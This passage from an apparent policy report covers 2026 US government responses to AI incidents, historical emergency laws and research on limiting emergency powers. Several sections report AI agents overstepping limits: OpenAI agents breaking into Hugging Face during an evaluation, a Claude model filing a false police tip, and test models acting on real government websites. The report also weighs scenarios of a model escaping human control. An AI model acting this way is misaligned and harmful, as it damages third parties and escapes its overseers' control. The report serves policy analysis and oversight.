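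3. A developer may then give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before giving it to other "trusted partners".
4. Those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access so that they can strengthen their defenses.

Participation is voluntary for developers. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI chief who was by then an outside adviser, secured the shorter window and resisted calls to make the scheme mandatory. Sacks and an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, also pushed for a clause saying that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

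Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, so the order's 30 days were a compromise of sorts. Those 30 days come before the model's release to partners, so the government may have longer before the public gets it. Still, METR needed 77 days to assess AI-driven research at Anthropic, which would have fit within the draft's 90 days but is more than twice the order's 30. A test of hacking ability is narrower and may take less time, but the order gives officials no right to an extension if the results worry them.

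Voluntary terms tend to weaken in negotiations like this one because companies can refuse them. An official who insists on 90 days risks getting nothing, and companies with access to the president can ask for changes until the signing. This was only one negotiation, in an administration already hostile to regulation, so a different president might have kept the longer period. But the official would still be in a weak position as long as no statute specified what happens if a developer declines.

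Ten days after the June order was signed, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter demanding that it obtain an export license, and the company withdrew two models the same day. The order did not prevent this because its clause on licensing limits only how that part of the order may be interpreted. The withdrawal was a much bigger concession than the voluntary testing period the administration had spent weeks negotiating.

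### Who heard about the July break-in

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Any official could have read about the attack by August, when METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The June order did not give federal agencies a right to learn of it sooner. It did not require companies to share information about their models, and its testing period was tied to a model's release, while the break-in happened during an evaluation.

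California had a reporting law, but it might not have helped. Since January 2026 the state has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to its emergency office within 15 days. A loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The law also covers models that deceive their own developer, but only when there is a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the definition does not cover the break-in, which OpenAI called a warning shot.

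A smaller incident from the same month shows how hard detection can be, even for the affected agency. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had the tip from the first day but no reason to think a machine had written it, and it was marked as spam. The incident took two months to be found and reported, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

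The most forceful public response to the Hugging Face attack came from California, which sued OpenAI on November 16, at least 108 days after the break-in. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Such a lawsuit concerns past conduct, and a judge will probably need many months to decide it. But once a case gets past its first stages, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which no federal official can do under the June order. A judge can also order a company to change its practices while the case continues.

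States can sue without waiting for Congress or a new agency, and their attorneys general routinely do. But lawsuits are slow for a government that needs an answer within weeks, because a judge has to learn the technology from two sets of hired experts before deciding anything important.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders to discuss the risks of AI. Hours later he signed an order requiring federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

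Calling AI "super intelligence" could have legal effects. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition. Researchers use the term much more narrowly. If the legal definition is as broad as the new label, a future statute restricting "super intelligence" would apply to ordinary chatbots, and officials would need another term for the systems that worry them most. A narrow definition could be valuable because it would give the government an official description of something close to the threshold of transformative AI before any dispute over a particular company.

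Chief executives of AI companies signed a separate accord the same day. Trump has called it "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce it in court. The Next Web reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Vice President JD Vance presented the approach as a preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Such an accord can set expectations quickly, and a company that breaks a promise it made at the White House risks embarrassment and perhaps retaliation. But developers who did not sign have made no promise. The accord also would not protect signatories from antitrust suits if they agreed to slow down together, as a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act could.

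To follow up on the accord, the administration set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) names its four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair, and Michael, the author of the Anthropic memorandum, is a vice chair. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who took over the government's personnel office that year.

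The leaders disagree on methods. Michael favors threats, such as the export controls he vowed in October to use, while Kupor has argued against fixed rules for AI. These positions are partly compatible, since both leave officials free to decide case by case. But decisions would then depend on who is in charge at the time, which would make them hard to predict for developers and for officials planning for an emergency.

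The first meeting produced a request for a report from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Self-improving AI would presumably fall under the last category. According to a White House account, participants did not discuss new laws or rules.

The task force responded more quickly to incidents. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by federal agencies. The task force took up the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Within a week of the disclosure, the task force's leaders warned all developers that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid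 responsibility, according to Stan. Michael will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

Officials lacked such a system in July, and it could save them weeks in detection. Choosing Michael to build it may be a mistake. Companies report honestly when they expect the recipient to use the information to fix a problem. In March, Michael treated a developer's public criticism as evidence that the company was a security risk, and a federal judge found that the resulting penalties were retaliation. A company with an embarrassing near miss might wait until it was sure of the facts, or tell another agency. Aviation regulators dealt with the same reluctance by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect their confidential safety reports.

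### A year without a declared emergency

Nobody declared an AI emergency in 2026, so the year's events are evidence of how officials use ordinary powers. In each case they started with the government's power as a customer, the export licensing system or a state's right to sue. Officials would probably start the same way in a real emergency, because those powers already have staff, forms and lawyers. It is much less certain that they would stop there, because a president who believed that a model was about to escape human control would have stronger reasons to try an emergency statute, and judges would have stronger reasons to allow it.

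The speed of these responses is also a poor guide to the timing of a future crisis. Officials acted within a day in February and June, but in February they already knew what they wanted and had no technical question to settle. The Pentagon skipped most of its assessment. In June, Commerce restricted two models that were already on the market. A decision about an unreleased model would begin with weeks of disagreement over what the model could do. The 27 days Anthropic needed to get a court order are probably a better guide, since judges would hear an emergency case on a similar schedule.

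In these disputes, the government sought looser limits on use, narrower access for foreigners and earlier notice of problems, but never a halt to research. Anthropic could comply with the June demand by switching off a service, and it kept its staff, chips and next training run. It is still unknown whether a threat would make a developer stop training. A company that expected to lead the world in AI within months might accept losing every government contract. It might also expect officials to need its help too badly to carry out their threats.

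Most of the evidence comes from one administration and one company. Anthropic could afford two simultaneous lawsuits and was publicly known for refusing certain uses. By February, before Hegseth set his deadline, its rivals had agreed to supply the Pentagon's new internal network. They may have agreed for commercial reasons or because they expected similar treatment if they refused, and the public record doesn't show which. If they feared that treatment, threats have more influence than the court cases suggest, because companies that gave in quietly left no rulings.

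## How past emergency laws were made, and what drafting them early achieved

None of the disputes of 2026 led to a new federal law. Officials used the powers they already had, which in the United States probably do not allow them to stop a training run. The alternative is to legislate. Legislatures have passed sweeping emergency laws within days, though people often dismiss legislation as too slow for a crisis. Sometimes officials had written a draft or a plan before the crisis, but it is less clear whether the early drafts helped pass those laws faster or made them better.

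### How long the laws took

| Law | Event that set it off | Earliest known draft | Reached the legislature | Enacted | Days in the legislature | Days from the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act (US) | March 4, 1933: Roosevelt takes office with most banks shut or restricted | March 5–9, 1933 | March 9, 1933 | March 9, 1933 | 0 | 5 |
| Atomic Energy Act (US) | August 6, 1945: Hiroshima | By July 19, 1945 | October 3, 1945 (first bill) | August 1, 1946 | 302 | 360 |
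| USA PATRIOT Act | September 11, 2001: terrorist attacks | September 19, 2001 | October 2, 2001 (first House bill) | October 26, 2001 | 24 | 45 |
| Bank rescue law (US) | September 15, 2008: Lehman Brothers fails | April 2008 (plan) | September 20, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 13 | 18 |
| CARES Act (US) | March 13, 2020: national emergency over Covid-19 | Mid-March 2020 | March 19, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 8 | 14 |
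| Coronavirus Act (UK) | March 11, 2020: World Health Organization declares a pandemic | By January 21, 2020 | March 19, 2020 | March 25, 2020 | 6 | 14 |

The Health Foundation's *Coronavirus Act 2020* gives the two British dates in March. Some official American dates are misleading because in 2008 and 2020 the Senate put its emergency text into unrelated bills that the House had already passed. The rescue law therefore formally dates from 2007 and the CARES Act from 2019. The table instead uses the day the emergency text reached Congress. The PATRIOT Act's final bill appeared three days before President George W. Bush signed it, but the House had been working on an earlier version for three weeks. The figures in the last column depend on when a crisis is taken to begin. The banking act took 5 days by the table's count, but 23 days counting from February 14, 1933, when Michigan closed its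 banks.

Apart from the atomic energy law, the slowest of these took 45 days, about a quarter of a 26-week window. Congress passed the fastest, a banking bill, almost unread. President Franklin Roosevelt had closed every bank in the country on March 6 under a 1917 law against trading with the enemy, which hardly fit a domestic panic. Officials wrote the bill over the next few days, partly from ideas that had circulated in the last weeks of the Hoover administration. On March 9 the chairman of the House banking committee read it aloud from the only copy in the chamber. The House passed it after about 40 minutes, and Roosevelt signed it that evening.

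The act's first section approved what the president had already done. A president who halted a training run under a doubtful statute might hope for the same approval, but Congress would have to be willing to give it. Truman reported his steel seizure to Congress, which did nothing, and he lost in court.

Early drafting doesn't explain the speeds in the table. Congress wrote the CARES Act, worth about $2 trillion, in little more than a week and passed it in eight days. The British government already had a draft on file, and its bill passed in six days. The table also lists only successes, apart from the long struggle over atomic energy. Including emergency bills that died in committee would make the record look slower.

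### An atomic energy bill written before Hiroshima

In the summer of 1945, before the public knew about the atomic bomb, the War Department was preparing a law to govern atomic energy. Kenneth Royall, a brigadier general and lawyer, and William Marbury, a private attorney advising the department, drafted a bill that gave control to a powerful commission. On July 19, three days after the first test explosion, they presented it to the Interim Committee, the small group that advised the secretary of war on atomic policy. The committee's minutes (Interim Committee, 1945) contain most of the objections that later defeated the bill.

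The draft gave four of the commission's nine seats to Army and Navy officers. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted only civilians. Royall replied that Congress would act faster if the commission reflected the military's interest. George Harrison, who was chairing, suggested instead letting the president hand the field to the military in a war or "threatened emergency", which would have made military control an emergency power rather than a permanent arrangement.

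Conant also disliked the commission's sweeping authority over university research. The committee agreed that the bill should require a numerical threshold below which laboratories could work freely, and Karl Compton, the president of MIT, thought it might be based on energy release. Rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation use the same approach.

On October 3, 1945, Truman asked Congress to act, warning that atomic force "in ignorant or evil hands could inflict untold disaster" (Truman Library, 1945). Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill. Congress had detailed legislation on a new technology eight weeks after Hiroshima. It could hardly have had this so soon if drafting had not started early.

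The bill then failed, although Bush and Conant now testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers and Robert Oppenheimer accepted the bill with some misgivings (Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*). Many scientists in the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories, who had taken no part in the drafting, campaigned against it because they and their allies in Congress thought it gave the military too much control. Truman withdrew his support, and on December 20 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that favored civilian control (Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*). Truman (1946) wrote to McMahon that the Senate's hearings had given the public a clearer view of the problem. He signed the final act on August 1, 1946.

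The draft's weakness was that the department running the program wrote it in secret. Royall and Marbury heard the main criticisms in a single morning, from people who largely shared their aims, yet the bill that went to Congress still gave the military more power than the bill's opponents would accept. The ten months of argument did little damage to security because the Army already owned the plants and the uranium, and it ran the plants until a civilian commission took over in January 1947. The American government would not have that control during a ten-month argument over an AI law, because private companies own the models and most of the machines.

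### "Break the Glass"

In late 2007 the US Treasury encouraged large banks to set up a joint fund to buy troubled assets, but the banks could not agree on prices and the fund never opened. According to a draft history from Brookings (2018), Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson came to see how little he could do about a systemic crisis without legal powers or public money. In February 2008 he asked his staff to work out options with the Federal Reserve.

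Two of Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's advisers, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote the "Break the Glass" plan. In April 2008, they and Paulson presented it to the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, as Bank Director's *Break the Glass* recounts. The plan mainly proposed that the Treasury buy $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks. The alternatives were to insure those assets, refinance individual mortgages, or put capital directly into the banks.

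Officials held the plan back for five months because they saw no chance that Congress would grant such a sum before a visible disaster. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15. According to Swagel (2009), investors then pulled their money out of money market funds, which froze a market that companies used for short-term borrowing and drove the Treasury to ask Congress for $700 billion. The three-page bill reached Congress five days after Lehman failed. One clause barred any court or agency from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions.

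Congress spent most of the next two weeks adding conditions, including an oversight board, a special inspector general, and the release of the money in installments. The House still rejected the bill on September 29, by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 7% that day. The Senate passed a revised version on October 1, and the House followed two days later. The April plan had prepared officials for the technical question of how to support banks, but not for what lawmakers would demand in return. If the Treasury had written reasonable oversight into its own draft, it might have avoided some of the delay.

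On October 14 the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks instead of mortgage assets, because buying those assets at a fair price had proved too slow to organize during a panic. It eventually put capital into nearly 700 lenders, according to another draft from Brookings (2018). The law permitted this because its definition of "troubled assets" included any other financial instrument whose purchase the secretary judged necessary for financial stability, after consulting the Fed's chairman. The April plan had listed capital injections as an alternative, so the early work was still useful, though the plan had recommended a different approach.

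The same definition also let the administration lend General Motors and Chrysler money from the bank fund in December, a week after a rescue for the car industry failed in the Senate. People who draft emergency laws for AI would face the same trade-off, because language flexible enough to cover a danger nobody foresaw will also cover some uses that legislators would have refused.

### A British draft for a different disease

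Britain had the most complete draft of any government in the table. According to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Coronavirus Act—Two Years On* (2022), Jeff King, a law professor at University College London, told MPs that some of the act came from legislation officials had drafted after Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. By January 21, 2020, the UK government's *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) had 22 clauses and seven schedules, which covered emergency registration of nurses, relaxed rules on mental health care and death certificates, school closures, and early release of prisoners.

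Officials thought the influenza draft would transfer easily. An official paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that the legal needs of a new contagion were "not fundamentally distinct" from those of influenza. In *Covid-19*, a March 9 paper for ministers, senior civil servants Hammond and Sweeney (2020) reported that the new bill was based on the influenza draft. Departments checked which of the measures dropped from that draft they now needed. The environment and food department asked to reuse a clause, written for a possible no-deal Brexit, that could force food companies to hand over information. Officials planned for the bill to become law by March 31, and it did on March 25.

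The bill was in draft for 58 days before ministers introduced it, and the Commons then passed it in one day. For most of that time, the government was still deciding how serious the disease was and what to do about it. Even the March 9 paper described a global pandemic as likely but "not yet fully certain". Having a draft ready shortens the time needed to authorize emergency powers, but it can't make ministers decide sooner that they need them.

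The draft's omissions were the more serious problem. Because the influenza plan assumed the virus would spread, the draft would mostly have helped public services cope with large numbers of sick and dead people. Mengesha and colleagues point out that British preparations failed to anticipate transmission by people without symptoms, which made Covid-19 so hard to contain. As Sinclair explains, the government made England's lockdown rules under a 1984 public health act. The furlough scheme, which eventually supported 11 million jobs, rested on a short section with no counterpart in the January draft. The chancellor announced the scheme the day after ministers introduced the bill.

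Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told the same committee that only 27 of 565 pandemic regulations had used powers in the Coronavirus Act. Three of the 27 ended earlier provisions, and 11 others concerned tenancies. The government had relied on 137 other acts. The draft was still useful, because the act did things the older laws could not, such as giving Scotland and Northern Ireland powers to make their own regulations. But the main powers came from a law that Parliament had updated in 2008, after the SARS epidemic, under normal conditions.

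Haste also limited Parliament's scrutiny. The UK Parliament's *Coronavirus Bill* had more than 70 clauses, over three times as many as the January draft, and both Houses dealt with it in three sitting days. In return, MPs got a vote every six months on whether the act's temporary powers should continue, but they had to accept or reject them all together after a debate of about 90 minutes. A committee of MPs concluded that Parliament had too little say (Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*). If officials had published the influenza draft in 2018, MPs could have taken their time debating most of its clauses.

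### A ventilator order and a five-month wait

Carrying out an emergency order can take much longer than signing it. On March 27, 2020, President Trump directed his health secretary to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make General Motors (GM) produce ventilators (Krisher, 2020, *Trump issues order in effort to force General Motors to produce ventilators*). GM received a contract 12 days later. According to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020), it was worth $489.4 million and required 6,132 ventilators by June 1 and all 30,000 by the end of August. GM finished the last one on August 31, 157 days after the order. A delay that long would use up more than 22 weeks of a 26-week window.

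Even that pace depended on a head start. GM and Ventec, a small ventilator maker, held their first calls on March 17. Within days they had a plan for obtaining every part, and crews began preparing GM's plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on March 25, two days before the order (Just Auto's *GM Kokomo plant will ship first 600 ventilators by end of April*). Negotiations had stalled because officials balked at a price of about $1 billion. BioPharma Dive reports that the DPA then proved important for logistics. The act could also make suppliers sell GM the parts it needed.

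The first machines reached Chicago-area hospitals by mid-April, but most came well after the projected peak of the pandemic, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) noted that they might go to the national stockpile instead. An order to build something for an AI emergency, such as a secure computing cluster for testing dangerous models, would probably face a similar delay. An order to switch something off need not take as long. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours.

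### Secret orders ready to sign

American presidents also have pre-drafted orders that require no vote. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have prepared presidential emergency action documents, which are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president can sign as soon as a crisis begins. They started as plans for governing after a nuclear attack. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for more oversight of them, counts 56 as of 2017. None has leaked, and there is no evidence that any committee of Congress has seen one. Declassified records about older versions describe detaining "dangerous persons", censoring news and suspending habeas corpus.

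At least one document bears on AI. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) analyzes records from the George W. Bush administration that show officials reviewing a draft order under the wartime shutdown power in section 706 of the Communications Act. The administration apparently added three more on the same subject, and an official noted that the power was "very broad". A president who wanted to disconnect a data center might therefore already have a suitable draft order.

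These drafts could cut authorization from weeks to minutes. But signing one doesn't give a president a power that Congress never granted, and nobody outside the executive branch has tested the drafts against the objections a judge would raise. *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy* (Abramsky, 2026), a September column, quotes opposing views of how courts would respond. Liza Goitein of the Brennan Center expects courts to strike down plainly unconstitutional orders even in a declared emergency. Mark Medish, a former White House official, thinks judges would struggle to stop a president "in real time". The steel and tariff cases support both views, because the government lost each case, but only after its measure had been in force for weeks or months.

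Secrecy also slows enforcement. A cloud company can't rehearse an order it has never seen, and its lawyers would first read it on the day the company had to obey it.

### Institutions that were already there

A government that can't know which law it will need might do better to build the bodies that would carry one out. The main support for this comes from Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study by the London institute Chatham House. They compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic, and conclude that crises speed up existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". In 2008 the central banks, finance ministries and G20 already existed, and the reforms mostly gave them more power. Covid-19 caused far more deaths but led to few lasting international mechanisms, partly,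 they argue, because the World Health Organization was already weak and could not enforce anything.

WannaCry, a program that encrypted computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was only months old but had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and experts passed much of the information through informal contacts. This case supports the argument less well than the banking crisis does. Some hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice came too late, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a domain name.

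Three cases are also too few to show which factor mattered. The health agencies that struggled with Covid-19 were older than the cyber center that coped with WannaCry, so having an agency in place before a crisis can't be enough. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves list other conditions: a cause nobody seriously disputes, experts people trust, and harm that falls on all the major powers alike.

Early drafting has also worked across borders. American negotiators drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments were ready to accept it. When governments were ready in 2016, they had a text to adopt.

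### What carries over to AI

Legislatures could probably act as quickly in an AI emergency as they have in past ones. If most members of Congress came to believe that a model was about to escape human control, they could pass a law within two weeks, as they did in 2008 and 2020. But in past emergencies, lawmakers acted after banks had closed, the Twin Towers had fallen or hospitals were filling. A model rapidly improving its successor inside a laboratory would not be visible in that way, and the evidence for it may be a redacted report that experts interpret differently. Lawmakers could easily spend most of the time available disagreeing about whether there was an emergency, and having a draft ready would not shorten that delay.

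Another difference is who bears the cost. The laws of 1933, 2008 and 2020 offered money or confidence to people who badly wanted it, and the banks had every reason to support their own rescue. A law to halt or ration AI training would impose losses on some of the richest companies in the world. The scientists who defeated the May-Johnson bill are a closer comparison, because they had expertise that Congress lacked and organized within weeks. AI developers also have expertise that Congress lacks, along with far more money and existing access to the president. Some of them might support a halt if it also bound their competitors, which would considerably weaken the opposition.

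The British experience suggests that officials risk preparing for the wrong emergency. An influenza bill full of rules for cremations was of little use for a lockdown, and a bill for taking dangerous chatbots off the market would be of little use against an unreleased model. Separate clauses that officials can combine as needed would be safer than a single finished bill, and the borrowed food-supply clause shows that drafters already work this way.

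Some AI emergencies would leave no time to legislate. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* observes that an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, while a malfunctioning or misused AI system could spread across connected networks in minutes, and investigators might not know who or what had caused the incident. Even the banking act of 1933 took five days from Roosevelt's inauguration to his signature, so officials facing such an emergency would have only the powers already in force.

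## What research finds about the abuse of emergency powers and the limits that work

Officials who can use only the powers already in force will want them to be broad, and so will a leader who faces no real emergency. Since September 11, 2001, legal scholars have argued over how far the law should restrain a government in a crisis. More recently, economists have tried to measure what the restraints achieve.

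### Three theories of emergency power

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency. They reason that every government trades some liberty for some security, and that the best balance shifts toward security in a crisis. The executive can move fast and has the intelligence reports. Judges may panic less, but they are no better at telling a necessary measure from a needless one. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that emergency powers accumulate from one crisis to the next. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do.

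Critics reply that deferring to the executive removes the people who would catch its mistakes. In 1944 the Supreme Court accepted the Army's claim that Japanese Americans on the West Coast were a security threat, while government lawyers withheld intelligence reports that contradicted it. Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, points out that emergency-room staff follow strict protocols because haste makes errors likely. The theory also relies on the executive knowing more than others, but AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does.

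In the 2003 article "Chaos and Rules", Oren Gross worries that when judges stretch the law to fit a crisis, it stays stretched after the crisis ends. He would rather have officials break the law, admit it and let the public judge them. Congress can then ratify the act, or a prosecutor can bring charges. An official who may go to prison has good reason to break the law only when the danger is grave. President Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861, when he suspended habeas corpus on his own authority and then defended the decision to Congress.

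This approach is weakest where it relies on the government to admit that it may have acted illegally. President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping began in October 2001, and the public learned of it from a newspaper more than four years later. If a president halted a training run on a doubtful legal basis, government lawyers would oppose admitting any doubt because the company would quote the admission in court. The public would also be judging the decision while still frightened.

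Bruce Ackerman's "The Emergency Constitution" (2004) proposes repeated legislative votes on whether to continue an emergency. The executive could act alone for about a week. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two months, 60% for the next two, 70% for two more, and 80% for every extension after that. As the threshold rose, a smaller and smaller minority could end the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

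If a halt on AI training lasted 26 weeks, Ackerman's schedule would require a majority vote in week 1, 60% around week 10 and 70% around week 18. In the US Senate, 31 opponents could then end the halt, so developers would need to persuade fewer senators than they would to defeat an ordinary bill.

Vermeule replied in 2006 that the proposal is self-defeating, because panicked legislators would either never enact the rule or ignore it when it mattered. France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 offers a partial test. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, and thirteen months after the attacks the vote was still 288 to 32, or 90%. Support fell below Ackerman's highest threshold of 80% only in May 2016, when a nearly empty chamber voted 46 to 20. If the law had required 80%, the government would surely have brought more of its members to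 vote. The emergency lasted almost two years, and parliament wrote several of its powers into ordinary law before it ended.

### What the cross-country data show

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency clauses. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) compare these clauses in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, using an index of six elements, each scored from 0 to 1. Three elements measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must consent and which events justify it. The other three cover the powers the government gains: dissolving parliament, suspending rights, and seizing property or censoring the media. A higher score means more freedom for the executive.

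They later used the index to ask whether stronger powers save lives in natural disasters, which governments do not choose. The sample covers 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 observations. Each observation is one country in one year with a disaster that affected at least one resident in a thousand. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(deaths) = α + β × ln(people affected) + γ × index + controls + error

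The controls include income, population, type of government, region and the previous year's deaths. If emergency powers work as intended, γ should be negative. It was positive for the powers a government gains, so more people died where the constitution gave the executive more power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this. Rules that made it easier to declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall, but they were associated with more deaths in earthquakes and floods. In serious disasters, governments with stronger powers also violated people's physical integrity more, through abuses such as torture and political killing.

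The pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which weakens the case that the extra powers caused the deaths. If they did, the harm should appear mainly when governments use them. Perhaps the leaders who write themselves strong powers also neglect flood defenses. The economists found no sign that disaster-prone countries had written stronger clauses, but that rules out only one alternative explanation. The index also scores constitutional text, which some governments ignore, and a flood is a poor analogy for a dispute over an unreleased AI model.

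Other studies disagree about whether strict rules help. Christian Davenport found in 1996 that countries with emergency clauses repressed their citizens less, while Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe found in 2004 that tighter limits on the executive were associated with more abuse. One possible reason is that governments sometimes break the rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, about one in seven. Autocrats broke the rules more often than democrats, and political turmoil led to more unlawful declarations than natural disasters did. Among emergencies with domestic causes, countries with two legislative chambers broke the rules more often than those with one, perhaps because a government that needs approval from both may be more tempted to bypass them.

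Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney also studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. That doesn't prove the emergency caused the erosion, because a leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a strong reason to declare a state of emergency.

### Fifty-one American emergencies

The United States had 51 national emergencies in force on November 5, 2026, according to a Brennan Center count reported in EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers*. The oldest dates from November 14, 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property. President Trump renewed it on November 3. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) gave only two reasons, that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that work on agreements from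 January 1981 was still going on.

Congress had passed the National Emergencies Act to end this habit. In the 1970s a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, as Little recounts for History.com, including Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. The act canceled them and introduced the yearly renewal. It also let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that such resolutions were unconstitutional, so Congress has needed a veto-proof majority ever since.

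In 2019 majorities in both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to fund a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later. House leaders can also prevent a vote. In March 2025 the House majority blocked members from forcing a vote on the emergencies behind the new tariffs by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days under the National Emergencies Act.

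The total of 51 makes the abuse look worse than it was, because most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreigners. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not rest on the sanctions law, all made after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. She found "surprisingly little abuse" in those decades. The act's wording was the same before and after 2019, so its limits cannot explain the earlier restraint. Presidents apparently held back by custom, which gives some support to Posner and Vermeule's view that politics restrains presidents more than law does, though the custom did not last.

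The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026, including 11 from the first 17 months of Trump's second term. A New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review (2025) found that presidents had averaged about seven per four-year term since 1981. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) finds that, excluding sanctions, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders in one year as any other president since 2000 had issued in a whole presidency. This measure is rough because it counts any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency".

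### How the safeguards compare

Short time limits work when someone other than the executive must approve extensions. Pennsylvania's governor could at first renew the state's Covid-19 emergency declaration every 90 days. The legislature voted to end it in June 2020, but the state's supreme court held that the governor could veto the resolution. In May 2021 voters amended the constitution to limit declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and to let the legislature end one without the governor's signature. The legislature ended the emergency three weeks later. The pandemic was easing by then, which made the vote easier, but its 2020 vote had no effect.

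When the executive can renew an emergency without anyone else's approval, a time limit mostly ends those that officials neglect to renew on time. The Brennan Center's list records an emergency over Russian uranium that expired in 2013 because it was not renewed, and one over Iran that technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice came late. A lapse can also remove a power that the government needs, as happened with the Defense Production Act in 2025.

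Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin propose that an emergency should end after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, unless Congress passes a law to continue it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would allow 30 days (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most emergencies under an earlier Senate version, though presidents might declare fewer or shorter ones (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). A 14-day limit would be tight for an AI emergency. Congress took 18 days after the collapse of Lehman Brothers to pass the 2008 bank rescue, and the danger then was visible to everyone. Approving an extension is simpler than writing a new law, so 30 days is probably workable.

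Renewal votes have a mixed record. French legislators kept approving renewals, but India's experience is more encouraging. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had the president sign an emergency proclamation at night, before the cabinet had met, and the emergency lasted 21 months. A 1978 constitutional amendment required a written cabinet decision, a two-thirds vote in parliament within a month and a new vote every six months. India proclaimed three national emergencies between 1962 and 1975 and has proclaimed none since. Gandhi's defeat in the 1977 election may have deterred later leaders as much as the amendment did.

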